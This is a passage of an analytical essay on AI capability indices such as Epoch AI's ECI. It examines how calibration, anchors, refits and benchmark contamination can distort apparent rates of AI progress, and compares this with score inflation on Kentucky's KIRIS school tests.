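The refitted model has four abilities. One mainly reflects ARC-AGI versions 1 and 2 and VPCT, and the other three correspond roughly to scientific knowledge, work as an agent, and older question-answering tests. The model predicted scores left out of the fit much better than a model with a single ability did. It placed the best AI models above every human group in science, but between average adults and experts on the puzzles. GPT-6's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI version 3 a few days later suggests that the experts' lead has since shrunk or disappeared.

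The four abilities are based on sparse data, with only 6% of the possible scores available. Repeated runs did not produce the same abilities until the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new releases in a model family usually improve on old ones. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently.

This result shows that people and models together need more than one dimension, but it doesn't show whether an AI index is sound, because the models could still all lie along a single line with people somewhere off it. The relevant evidence for an index of models is models swapping ranks with one another, as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 did between versions 2 and 3 of ARC-AGI.

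A large difference between a model's scores on two tests doesn't show that they measure different abilities, because one test may just be harder. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the ARC puzzles, notes that language models scored over 90% on many parts of MMLU, a broad knowledge test, but under 20% on ARC-AGI-2, and concludes that knowledge and fluid reasoning are "orthogonal", or unrelated. A single ability could produce the same gap. If both tests had a slope of 0.1 and ARC-AGI-2 was 36 ECI points harder, a model that scored 90% on MMLU would score 20% on ARC-AGI-2. The survey's scores are also out of date, since the best models now exceed 90% on both tests.

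Difficulty also complicates attempts to group benchmarks statistically. *a fast and loose clustering of llm benchmarks* grouped 27 benchmarks by how similarly they ranked models. ARC-AGI versions 1 and 2 fell into a group with VPCT, FrontierMath and METR's time horizon, while the ECI fell into another with graduate science and competition mathematics tests. ARC-AGI might measure a different ability, but the split could also reflect difficulty, since tests on which most models score close to zero will look alike whatever they measure. The author calls the ARC-AGI group the "leftovers" and can find little in common among its members except that they are recent, difficult and beyond older models.

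The external benchmark can also mismeasure ability. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) notes that neural networks often reach correct answers through accidental patterns in the data, so high accuracy on ARC puzzles may not show a general ability to reason abstractly. A model could therefore do better on ARC-AGI than its index value predicts even if the index has not underrated it.

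If an index predicts a score of 60% on ARC-AGI and the model gets 35%, the index may be wrong or the puzzles may require a second ability. The evaluator can't tell which from this result alone and has to look at how the same model does on other outside tests.

| Other results for the model | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| It also falls short on unrelated tests, such as software work and science | The index overrates the model |
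| It also falls short on abstract puzzles with other formats and makers, but not on unrelated tests | The puzzles require a second ability |
| It falls short only on ARC-AGI | Format, harness or differences in training |

The middle row is the hardest to establish because it needs several good puzzle tests. ARC-AGI versions 1 and 2 don't count as two separate tests because they share a format and a developer.

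### How often benchmark makers check validity

Comparing an AI capability index with an external benchmark is easier when the benchmark's makers have already gathered evidence about what it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how often benchmark makers do this. For the study, 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models, drawn from the proceedings of leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences up to 2024.

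Just over half of the papers, 53.4%, gave any evidence of construct validity. The reviewers were fairly generous, since they counted papers whose authors merely suggested that their design captured users' needs better. More specific evidence was rarer. Only 35.2% of the papers compared the new benchmark with others of the same phenomenon, 32.4% included a human baseline, and 31.2% made a comparison with a more realistic setting. (When two reviewers read the same paper, they agreed only moderately, so the exact percentages are uncertain.)

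Many papers were also unclear about what their benchmarks were intended to measure. About 78% defined it, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Without an agreed definition, a low correlation between two reasoning benchmarks may mean that one is bad or that their makers meant different things by "reasoning".

Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. If a benchmark from one of the other papers doesn't match an index, an evaluator has to estimate the benchmark's noise before deciding whether the mismatch needs explaining.

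## How the calibration of the scale can exaggerate progress

An index can rank every model correctly, closely match an outside benchmark and still misstate the speed of progress. One possible reason is the calibration of the scale, meaning the benchmarks' fitted difficulties and discriminations and the units the evaluators chose. Calibration effects are differences in index scores that come from these estimates and choices, not from the models. They are a problem for one use that Ho and colleagues propose for their method, which is detecting the kind of rapid acceleration that automated AI research might cause.

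### Order, correlation and speed

Suppose the best model's true capability rises by 10 units a year. An index gives one point per unit up to 30 units and 1.5 points for each unit above that.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True capability | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Index | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 45 | 60 |

Both rows rise every year, so the rank correlation is 1.00. The linear correlation is 2,075 / √(1,750 × 2,487.5), or about 0.99. But the index gains 10 points a year up to year 3 and 15 points a year afterwards, which shows a 50% speed-up that did not happen.

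Stretching part of the scale doesn't change the rank correlation if the order is preserved, and it changes the linear correlation only slightly. If the index gave two points per unit above 30, the pace of progress would seem to double there, and the correlation would be 0.98. At three points per unit, the pace would seem to triple, and the correlation would still be 0.96. With ten models, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.96 runs from about 0.84 to 0.99, so it would hardly be possible in a study of that size to distinguish an accurate index from one that triples the apparent pace.

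A rate of progress, by contrast, depends directly on the stretch. If the index is a function f of true capability C, then

rate of the index = f′(C) × rate of C

where f′(C) is the number of index points per unit of capability at level C. Dividing the recent rate by the earlier one gives

slope ratio of the index = true slope ratio × (recent f′ / earlier f′)

In the example this is 1.0 × (1.5 / 1.0), or 1.5. A uniform stretch of the scale cancels out, so the ratio changes only if the stretch differs between the levels of older and newer models.

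The scale can also understate progress. If the index gave half a point per unit above 30, progress would appear to slow by half, and the linear correlation would again be 0.99. A compressed scale can even hide a real acceleration. If true progress sped up by 50% at year 3 and the index gave two-thirds of a point per unit from then on, the index would still rise in a straight line.

### Misjudged discrimination

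A benchmark's discrimination, α, determines how many index points a gain in its score is worth. Solving the ECI equation for capability, a rise from score p to score q is worth

[ln(q / (1 − q)) − ln(p / (1 − p))] / α

For a rise from 50% to 90%, the numerator of this fraction is ln 9, or 2.197, so the gain is 11.0 points if α is 0.20 and 14.6 points if α is 0.15. If the true value is 0.20 and the fit produces 0.15, every gain on that benchmark is a third too large. The opposite error makes every gain a quarter too small.

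This distorts the slope ratio only if the errors differ between the benchmarks that place older models and those that place newer ones. They may well differ, because it is difficult to estimate a new, hard benchmark's discrimination, or how steeply its scores rise with capability. Evaluators need scores from models of several known capabilities, but only the newest models get informative scores on such a benchmark, and their capabilities are uncertain too. A shallow curve with models far apart in capability predicts the same scores as a steep curve with models close together. Epoch AI notes that capability, difficulty and slope are strongly correlated in its fit, which is why the standard sampling settings need about 12,000 draws per chain.

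When the scores leave a benchmark's slope uncertain, the starting assumptions of the fit have more influence. The current ECI assumes that slopes cluster around a typical value, with a spread that the fit estimates from the data. At the spread Epoch AI starts from, 90% of slopes lie between 0.44 and 2.3 times the typical one. The clustering assumption pulls poorly measured slopes towards the typical value. A new benchmark that is steeper than usual will therefore get too low a slope, which makes gains on it look too large, while gains on an unusually shallow one will look too small.

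In a fit to models released up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the frontier rose 1.85 times as fast after April 2024 as before. Misjudged discrimination could explain all of that acceleration only if the slopes of the newer benchmarks were 46% too low relative to those of the older ones. An error of that size across many benchmarks seems unlikely. But if the newer slopes were a quarter too low (for example, 0.15 instead of 0.20), the true ratio would be 1.39, and the acceleration would be less than half as large as it looked.

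### Few hard benchmarks near the frontier

Errors in individual slopes partly cancel when many benchmarks help place a model on the scale. If each slope is off by about 20% at random, the average error is about 5% over 16 equally informative benchmarks, about 12% over three, and the full 20% with only one. An index may include 40 benchmarks but have only a handful that separate the best models, so the size of a unit at the top of the scale can depend on very few tests.

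*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's use of the ECI method, points out that the method puts models and benchmarks on the same scale, so evaluators can check how many benchmarks lie below a model's level. The shortage of hard tests also affects evaluations that don't use an index. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November assessment, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

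A gap between easy and hard benchmarks causes a related problem. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.20, and the only models that fall between them score 95% on the easier one and 5% on the harder one. The equation puts these models 14.7 points above the first benchmark and 14.7 below the second, so the benchmarks are 29.4 points apart. With scores of 97% and 3%, the distance would be 34.8 points, and with 93% and 7%, it would be 25.9. Changing each score by two percentage points therefore adds or removes several points of apparent progress for every model that later crosses the gap.

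A shortage of hard tests can exaggerate or understate progress. The index will rise too fast if the newest models happen to be unusually good at the few tests that still separate them, and too slowly if those tests cover a weakness of the newest models.

### Noise near the ceiling

Near the top of a benchmark the logistic curve is almost flat, so a small error in the score becomes a large error in capability:

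error in capability ≈ error in score / (α × p × (1 − p))

*A benchmark is a sensor* uses a deliberately simple model of the ECI data to estimate that a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath would put an AI model at 161.6 ± 0.75 points, while a score of 95% would put it at 176 ± 4. The error is about five times as large at 95% because it is inversely proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the score, and this product falls from 0.25 to 0.0475.

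The current ECI assumes that the noise in the scores also shrinks towards the ceiling, which would make the error in capability only 2.3 times as large at a score of 95% as at 50%. The assumption is reasonable for the luck involved in answering a limited number of questions, which does shrink. But differences in how evaluators set up a test may not shrink, and if they don't, the fit gives too much weight to scores near the ceiling.

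Noise can also bias capability estimates. Suppose a model's true score is 95% on a benchmark with a slope of 0.20. If it scores 97% by chance, the capability estimate from that benchmark rises by 2.7 points, but if it scores 93%, the estimate falls by only 1.8. Equal errors in either direction therefore raise the estimate by about 0.4 points on average. Near the floor, they lower it by the same amount. An index will tend to overestimate its newest models if it relies mainly on tests they have nearly saturated, and underestimate them if it relies on tests they have barely started to solve.

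Choosing the best model of each period can also exaggerate progress. Epoch AI's trend lines use the models with the highest index value at the time of their release, and some of them reached the top partly by luck. If three models are equally capable and their estimates have a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest estimate will be 1.7 points too high on average, compared with about 0.8 for a standard deviation of 1 point. The trend therefore rises too fast if estimates get noisier over time. In the data that Epoch AI used in September 2026, however, the 90% interval was 9.3 points wide for the original GPT-4, 2.3 for GPT-5.1 and 6.4 for Claude Fable 5. Luck may have raised the start of the trend as well as its end, and if it raised the start more, the overall rise would look too slow.

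Faulty questions can make the index understate progress near the ceiling. If 5% of a benchmark's questions have a wrong answer key, even a perfect model scores 95%. A model that improves from 90% to 99% on the sound questions then goes from 85.5% to about 94% overall. At a slope of 0.20, the real improvement equals 12.0 points on the index, but the index would show 4.9 unless the evaluators corrected for the lower ceiling.

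**Perfect scores.** In the ECI equation, only an infinitely capable model would be expected to score 100%, so Epoch AI treats any score above 99.9% as 99.9% before fitting, and any score below 0.1% as 0.1%. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21, a score of 99.9% corresponds to a capability 32.9 points above the benchmark's difficulty. For the same model, a cut-off of 99% would make this 21.9 points, and a cut-off of 99.99% would make it 43.9.

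In a full fit, the model's other scores and the allowance for noise reduce the effect but don't remove it. Tim H (2026) pointed out the problem in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, soon after Epoch AI switched to the current method. Models with many perfect scores tend to be the newest. A cut-off too close to 100% exaggerates their lead, and one too far below 100% understates it.

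### A thin link between sets of tests

When models have been run on different benchmarks, linking uses the benchmarks or models that the sets of results have in common to put all the models on one scale. Developers need linking when they combine public benchmarks with internal ones, which have been run only on their own models. Anthropic's AECI depends on such a link.

Suppose models A and B have taken both public and internal tests, and the public tests put B 4 points above A. On an internal test, A scores 40% and B scores 60%. For a difference of 4 points to produce those scores, the internal test must have a slope of 0.203. A newer model, C, takes only the internal test and scores 90%, which puts it 8.8 points above B.

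Now suppose noise in the public scores had put B 5 points above A instead of 4. The slope of the internal test would be 0.162, and C would be 11.0 points above B. This one-point error in the link would stretch every distance on the internal test by a quarter. If the public tests had put B only 3 points above A, every distance would have shrunk by a quarter.

A thin link is as likely to understate progress as to exaggerate it. But the error affects every later model in the same direction, so it looks like a change in the pace of progress rather than random scatter. Adding more new models doesn't help if they have only internal test scores. Using shared models whose scores are far apart helps more. If A and B were 20 points apart instead of 4, the same one-point error would change the unit by only 5%.

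### New data and new tests

Epoch AI fits all the data jointly, so new results can shift the index values of older models even if those models' own scores have not changed. Comparing the ECI values from its analysis of models up to December 2025 with those from September 2026 shows how large these shifts can be.

| Model | First fit | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 91.44 | 95.96 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.80 | 126.19 |
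| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 (anchor) | 130 (anchor) |
| GPT-5 | 150 (anchor) | 150 (anchor) |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.03 | 153.31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.99 | 153.06 |

The first fit had Gemini 3 Pro almost two points ahead of GPT-5.2. In the second, Gemini 3 Pro lost about one point and GPT-5.2 gained more than one, which put GPT-5.2 ahead by a quarter of a point. Both changes are well within the 90% intervals, so neither fit was clearly wrong. A headline about which of the two led in December 2025 would have depended on the date of the fit.

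The change in LLaMA-7B's value matters more for claims about speed. Between the first and second fits, the distance from LLaMA-7B to Claude 3.5 Sonnet shrank from 38.6 to 34.0 points (12%), while the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 stayed at 20 because Epoch AI defines it as 20. The later distance therefore grew by 13% relative to the earlier one. This is weak evidence about Epoch AI's trend lines, since LLaMA-7B was a small model and not at the frontier, but it shows that a refit can change the size of the unit more in one part of the scale than in another.

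For the first analysis, Epoch AI had added models from before 2023, which have few test results. It reported that this hardly changed the ranking, with the largest move being Claude 3 Haiku's from 97th to 102nd place, and said it was confident that the general trends had not changed. Stable ranks cannot establish that, because stretching parts of the scale can change the gaps between scores without changing their order. Epoch AI's statement that its conclusions stay much the same without the added models is better evidence.

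Changing the tests has a more obvious effect on an index that averages scores. On September 1, 2026, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 66, its highest to date. The same model scores 53 on version 4.3 of the index.

| Model | September 1, 2026 | Version 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62 | 50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 |

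Artificial Analysis revised the index twice between the columns. Version 4.2, released on September 4, 2026, dropped the saturated GPQA Diamond and added two harder tests of professional work. It also doubled the weight of tests with private questions or answers to 40% and re-anchored the Elo scale for two of its tests. Version 4.3 replaced a banking test with a broader test of business workflows and moved to a harder edition of Terminal-Bench. Fable 5.1 scored 91.4% on the old edition and 52.0% on the new one. Because Terminal-Bench has a weight of 10%, this change alone lowered the model's index score by 3.9 points.

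There was a similar drop earlier, in June 2026, when Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 64.9 at its release and listed it at 60 on version 4.1 a week later.

The four models in the table rank in the same order in both columns, but the gaps between them differ. Fable 5.1's lead over Fable 5 fell from 4 points to 3, while its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 5 to 6. GPT-6 Astra led GPT-5.6 Sol by 4 points on version 4.2 and by 6 on version 4.3. Rounding may explain part of these changes, but the new Terminal-Bench alone contributes 1.9 points to Astra's current lead over GPT-5.6 Sol.

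Adding harder tests to an index makes progress look slower. Someone who compared GPT-5.6 Sol's 61 from September 1 with GPT-6 Astra's 53 on version 4.3 would conclude that OpenAI's best model had become 8 points worse, although Astra is 6 points ahead of Sol when both are scored on version 4.3. Easier tests would exaggerate progress in the same way. The remedy is to recalculate the older models' scores on the new version before drawing a trend, as Artificial Analysis did for the models in the table. The company also says it held back updates to keep the index stable during major model launches.

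The ECI largely avoids sudden drops because the fit gives harder tests a higher difficulty, but it is still sensitive to the mix of tests. If most new benchmarks test coding, the index increasingly reflects coding ability, so it will rise faster if the newest models have improved most at coding than if they have improved most at something else.

### Changed anchors

Anchors are the models or benchmarks whose values evaluators hold fixed to define the scale's units. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* lists GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting as one anchor at launch and mentions a rough plan to keep the anchors as new benchmarks are added. An early fit by Epoch AI put GPT-5 at its high setting at 149.63, and the analysis of models up to December 2025 lists it at exactly 150.

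On its own, that change of anchor would increase every distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 1.9% (20 / 19.63). It would not affect a slope ratio, and it does not explain most of the movement between the two fits. The score for OpenAI's o3, at its high setting, rose from 144.25 to 146.76, and the new anchor accounts for only about 0.3 of those 2.5 points. The rest must come from other changes in the data or the fit.

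Changing the anchors distorts the apparent pace of progress if a chart combines values from before and after the change. Suppose Epoch AI kept Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 but moved GPT-5 from 150 to 160, which would make every gap between models 50% larger. A chart that kept the old values up to GPT-5 and then added gaps measured on the new scale would show steady progress as speeding up by 50%. If GPT-5 moved to 140 instead, the chart would show steady progress as slowing by half. Epoch AI says it may revisit the anchors as it adds models and benchmarks, so anyone who copies ECI values into a chart should note the date of the fit.

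On November 11, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new ECI record of 174, above what the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra would have predicted. The trend line that Epoch AI fitted to its September data reaches about 168 in early November, with a 90% prediction interval up to about 174. Fable 5.2 is about 6 points above that line, but Epoch AI changed its fitting method between the September data and the November announcement. Without a trend line on the new scale, a reader cannot tell how much of the 6 points comes from the model rather than the change in method.

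### The Bayesian refit and gaps between models

The new method dates from November 4, 2026. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Álvarez and Barry (2026) give better-justified uncertainty estimates and the ability to compare models directly as the reasons for the change. Epoch AI had previously estimated uncertainty by refitting the index to resampled data.

The Bayesian fit normally produces 4,000 draws. Each draw is a complete set of capabilities, difficulties, slopes and noise levels that is plausible given the scores. Epoch AI converts each draw to the ECI scale separately, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 in every draw.

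An evaluator can compare two models by subtracting their values within each draw. Suppose three draws put model A at 159, 162 and 165, and model B at 157, 159 and 162. A is ahead in every draw, by 2, 3 and 3 points, but the separate intervals don't show this because they overlap. The values move together because both models took many of the same tests, so a draw with higher difficulty estimates for those tests raises both models' values.

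The size of this effect depends on the correlation r between the two models' values across draws:

variance of the gap = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × r × (standard deviation of A) × (standard deviation of B)

Suppose two models are 3 points apart, and each value has a standard deviation of 1.8. If the values were uncorrelated, the 90% interval for the gap would be 3 ± 4.2, and it would be unclear which model was better. With a correlation of 0.8, the interval would be 3 ± 1.9, and the lead would be fairly secure. Comparing the models' separate intervals leaves out this correlation, so it can make a real lead look doubtful. The correlation narrows the interval less for models that share few tests, since their errors have less in common.

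The published intervals also depend on the anchors, which by definition have no uncertainty. Every other interval describes a model's position relative to the anchors, so intervals tend to be narrow for models near an anchor and wide for distant ones. In the September data, which used the same two anchors, the intervals were 2.3 points for GPT-5.1, 5.0 for GPT-5.5 and 17.8 for LLaMA-7B. GPT-5.1's narrow interval means that its position relative to GPT-5 is well known. Evaluators don't necessarily know more about its capability in general. If Epoch AI anchored the scale to two models from 2026, the narrow intervals would be at the top of the scale.

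An evaluator can also use the draws to estimate the uncertainty in rates of progress, by calculating the slope ratio in each draw and reporting the range. That range includes the uncertainty about each benchmark's difficulty and slope, and thus much of the uncertainty from a shortage of hard tests or a thin link. It leaves out errors that all the draws share, since every draw uses the same benchmarks, the same logistic curve, a single capability per model and the same cut-off for perfect scores. If one of these is wrong, the range can be narrow and still miss the true ratio.

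### Whether equal steps are equal gains

The argument so far depends on the assumption that capability has a true scale, which an index can match or distort. Epoch AI holds a similar view, that equal ECI steps should in theory be equally "impressive". Critics object that capability has no natural unit, so there is no fact about whether two such steps are equal gains.

The objection has a mathematical basis. Define a new measure θ for each model by

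θ = 2^((C − 130) / 5)

so that θ doubles with every five ECI points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 1, GPT-5 gets 16, and Claude Fable 5, at 162.48 in the September data, gets about 90. If δ is a benchmark's difficulty converted in the same way, the ECI equation becomes

score = θ^k / (θ^k + δ^k), where k = 5α / ln 2

This equation predicts exactly the same score as the one in θ for every model on every benchmark, so no benchmark result can show that C is the right scale and θ the wrong one.

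The same models with the same scores can show constant progress on the ECI and rapidly accelerating progress on the θ scale. The step from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 is 12.5 points on the ECI, smaller than the 20 points from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. On the θ scale, the later step is 74 units and the earlier one 15, so the later step is about five times as large. At a steady 14 ECI points a year, the rate Epoch AI found for frontier reasoning models, θ grows sevenfold every year.

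Epoch AI compares the ECI to an IQ test, which supports the critics' argument. Test makers set the spacing of IQ points by convention to make scores follow a bell curve, so the step from 100 to 115 is not necessarily the same increase in intelligence as the step from 130 to 145. The psychologist Joel Michell has criticized psychologists more generally for assuming that the traits they study are quantities without showing it.

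The ECI's unit does have a definite meaning, because each extra point multiplies a model's odds on a given benchmark by a fixed factor. A claim that the frontier is rising twice as fast in ECI points is therefore a claim about how fast models' odds on benchmarks are growing, and it can be true or false. Most readers, though, take "AI is improving twice as fast" to mean more than that.

Even this narrower claim holds only if a logistic curve, with its position and steepness adjusted, fits every benchmark. If each benchmark could have a rising curve of any shape, the evaluator could stretch or compress parts of the scale without reordering the models, then reshape the curves to fit the data equally well. The benchmark scores would then determine only the order of the models. Evaluators can test the logistic assumption by looking for systematic errors in the predicted scores, but they need results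 from many models at different levels on each benchmark, and few such results exist for hard new benchmarks.

The objection seems right when people say how much capability has grown without saying what they are measuring. It is weaker when they name the quantity they care about. If five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's time horizon at every level, then equal ECI gains correspond to equal numbers of doublings, though not to equal numbers of added hours. Someone planning for AI systems that can work alone for a week could reasonably use either doublings or hours, as long as they say which.

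The choice of unit also matters less for a sudden change than for a gradual one. Converting C to θ turns a straight line into a smooth curve, but it cannot add a sharp bend. If the index bends sharply at a particular date, either the rate of progress changed at that date or the size of the unit changed at the level models had reached.

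## Score gains that come from preparing for the tests

A well-calibrated index can still rise faster than capability if developers prepare their models for the benchmarks it uses. Suppose a model's score on a benchmark with a slope of 0.10 rises from 50% to 70%. The ECI equation correctly converts this to 8.5 index points. But on new questions of the same kind and difficulty, which nobody could have prepared for, the score rises only from 50% to 60%, or 4.1 points. The other 4.4 points are score inflation, the part of a test gain that exceeds the gain in the ability the test is meant to measure. Evaluators can correct a stretched scale by refitting it, but refitting doesn't remove inflation because the scores themselves are inflated.

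The fit reveals inflation only when the inflation is uneven across benchmarks. If one benchmark's questions leak, new models will score higher on it than their other scores predict, and the residuals will show this. If developers prepare for every benchmark about equally, the fitted capabilities will include the whole gain.

### How preparation raises scores

The most direct route to these gains is contamination, where test questions or their answers end up in the training data. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from public Python projects, is a well-documented case. A model passes a task if its code change passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about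 each task. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original human-written fix or exact details of the problem. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only its ID.

OpenAI's results for GPT-5.2 give some indication of how much of a score comes from memory. The model solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning included roughly which version of the software had introduced it. If all 31 successes depended on such knowledge, it contributed 6.2 percentage points to GPT-5.2's score. By comparison, the best score on the benchmark had risen 6.0 points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%.

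OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that demanded details or features the task description left out. These flaws made about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks nearly impossible, so a model relying on skill alone would struggle to score much above 84%. As scores approach that limit, one of the few ways left to improve is to have seen the answers beforehand.

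Developers can also train on tasks similar to a benchmark's without using any of its questions, as ARC Prize believes happened with its first two sets of puzzles. Epoch AI notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, optimise for benchmarks more aggressively than developers of proprietary ones. The ECI may therefore understate proprietary models' lead. For example, if preparation adds 4 points to an open model's score and 1 point to a proprietary model's, a true gap of 10 points will appear as 7 points.

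Selective reporting can inflate an index even if every published score is accurate. Suppose a model's results on eight benchmarks scatter around its true capability with a standard deviation of 3 index points. If the developer publishes only the best four, their average will be about 2.2 points too high. Epoch AI's own test runs reduce this bias. If developers always selected results in the same way, the bias would raise the scores of old and new models equally and leave the measured rate of progress unchanged. But if selection became stricter over time, progress would look faster than it was.

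A company with internal tests can also choose which ones to keep. Saturation and faulty questions are good reasons to drop a test, but the choice is risky once the company has seen the results. Suppose a new model improves on ten internal tests by 5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 4, and the company drops the three with the smallest gains because they seem uninformative. The average gain on the other seven will be about 6.8 points. If the company does this with each new model, every step on the chart will be too large, and outsiders will never see the discarded tests.

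Finally, a model can score higher if it reasons for longer, makes several attempts or runs in better software during the test, as GPT-6 Astra did on ARC-AGI-3. A customer who can use the same set-up at an acceptable cost gets the extra performance too. The higher score is evidence that AI systems can do more, but not that the underlying model has improved.

To separate gains due to tools from gains due to the model, an evaluator can rerun the older model with the new tools. Suppose an older model scored 40% with old tools and a newer one scores 65% with new tools. If the older model scores 55% with the new tools, 15 points of the 25-point gain come from the tools and 10 from the model. A simpler method is to test all models with the same set-up. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, does this, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. However, any single set-up may suit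 some models better than others.

Scores also depend on parts of the test set-up unrelated to the model's effort. In some customer service tests, a language model plays the customer. Caban cites a study in which agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played that role. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.10, a change from 50% to 59% corresponds to 3.6 index points.

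### Kentucky's two tests

Education researchers have studied score inflation for decades, and one of their best-known cases comes from Kentucky. In 1992, the state introduced a test called the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS). According to Education Week (2001), the goal was for every student to reach the "proficient" level within 20 years. The state rewarded or sanctioned schools based on their progress, and Education Week (1998) reported that it put the entire staff of some schools on probation.

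Scores on Kentucky's state test, KIRIS, rose quickly. In their 1998 RAND report, *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron examined whether students had really learned more. They compared KIRIS with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that samples students in each state and had no consequences for Kentucky's schools.

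NAEP serves here as an audit test, a second test of the same skills that nobody has a reason to prepare for. Children who have become better readers should do better on any fair reading test, but if they have mainly become better at the state's own test, most of the gain will be missing from the audit. This comparison requires the two tests to cover similar material, and KIRIS was designed to measure much the same skills as NAEP. Koretz told Education Week (2008) that fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on KIRIS from 1992 to 1994 but fell slightly on NAEP.

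A separate analysis, *Exploring Data and Methods to Assess and Understand the Performance of SSI* (Lee, McIntire and Coladarci, 2004), compared the shares of Kentucky students at or above the proficient level in mathematics. The shares rose on both tests, but much less on NAEP.

| Grade and test | 1992 | 1996 | Standardised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 4, KIRIS | 5% | 14% | 0.32 |
| Grade 4, NAEP | 13% | 16% | 0.08 |
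| Grade 8, KIRIS | 13% | 28% | 0.38 |
| Grade 8, NAEP | 14% | 16% | 0.06 |

The last column uses Cohen's h, which puts changes in percentages on a common scale:

h = 2 × arcsin(√p₂) − 2 × arcsin(√p₁)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the earlier and later shares. For KIRIS in grade 4, the gain is 0.767 − 0.451, or 0.32. The gain on NAEP was 25% of the gain on KIRIS in grade 4 and 16% in grade 8. These percentages hardly depend on where the test makers set the cutoff for proficiency, since the same calculation for the share of students in the lowest category gives 25% and 18%. But neither NAEP gain in the table was statistically significant, so the true percentages could be considerably higher or lower.

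Teachers' accounts point to score inflation. *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) reports a survey in which teachers attributed the early gains in their schools much more to test preparation and familiarity than to improved knowledge or skills.

But Lee and colleagues describe another possible cause, a calibration effect. Kentucky linked each year's test to the one before, so comparing 1992 with 1996 depended on four successive links, each with its own error, whereas NAEP linked the two years directly. Kentucky also dropped multiple-choice questions during that period.

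The comparison with Maine is also hard to explain by pressure alone. Maine's state test had lower stakes than Kentucky's, yet in grade 4 its standardised gain was 0.39, against 0.03 on NAEP, a larger discrepancy than Kentucky's. In grade 8 the discrepancy was smaller, with gains of 0.34 on the state test and 0.16 on NAEP. The reason may partly be that teachers can feel pressure without official penalties. Koretz told the education magazine Tes that it is enough for teachers to think that test scores are what will matter for them. Similarly, nobody fines AI developers for low benchmark scores, but customers and investors compare the results.

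More recent data suggest that the problem is common but usually milder than in Kentucky. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026), which covers all states from 2009 to 2024, estimates that state tests overstate progress on NAEP by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years. Kentucky's excess in mathematics was roughly two to three times that, if the two units are comparable. NAEP's two-year trends had a reliability of 0.49, so about half of the variation in these trends between states was error. An audit of one state over two years can therefore easily mislead, and the average over many states is much more informative.

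### Auditing an index

To apply the method to AI, an evaluator compares the gain on an index's inputs with the gain on an outside test that developers have not prepared for. The tests have different units, so each gain needs to be standardised first:

standardised gain = (newer models' average − older models' average) / standard deviation in a fixed reference group

audit share = standardised gain on the audit test / standardised gain on the index inputs

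The reference group should consist of the same models for both tests. Suppose their scores have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points on the index inputs and 9 on the audit test. Between two generations, the leading models' average rises from 50% to 74% on the inputs and from 30% to 39% on the audit. The standardised gains are 24/12 = 2.0 and 9/9 = 1.0, so the audit share is 50%. (If scores are close to 0% or 100%, the evaluator should first convert them with the logistic curve.)

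The precision of the audit limits the precision of the share. If the standard error of the audit gain is 0.2 standard deviations, the 95% interval for the share runs from about 30% to 70%, even ignoring error in the index inputs.

If only half of the index's gain appears on the audit test, the other half is not necessarily inflation. The audit test may partly measure another ability, one on which the models have improved less. It helps to know the share of the gain that appeared on the audit test in an earlier period, when developers had less reason to prepare. If the share was 50% all along, the index exaggerates the amount of progress but not its change in pace. If the share fell from 80% to 50% while the index's slope ratio was 2.0, the corrected ratio would be 2.0 × 0.5/0.8, or 1.25, assuming that the whole fall is due to inflation.

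### When developers prepare for the audit too

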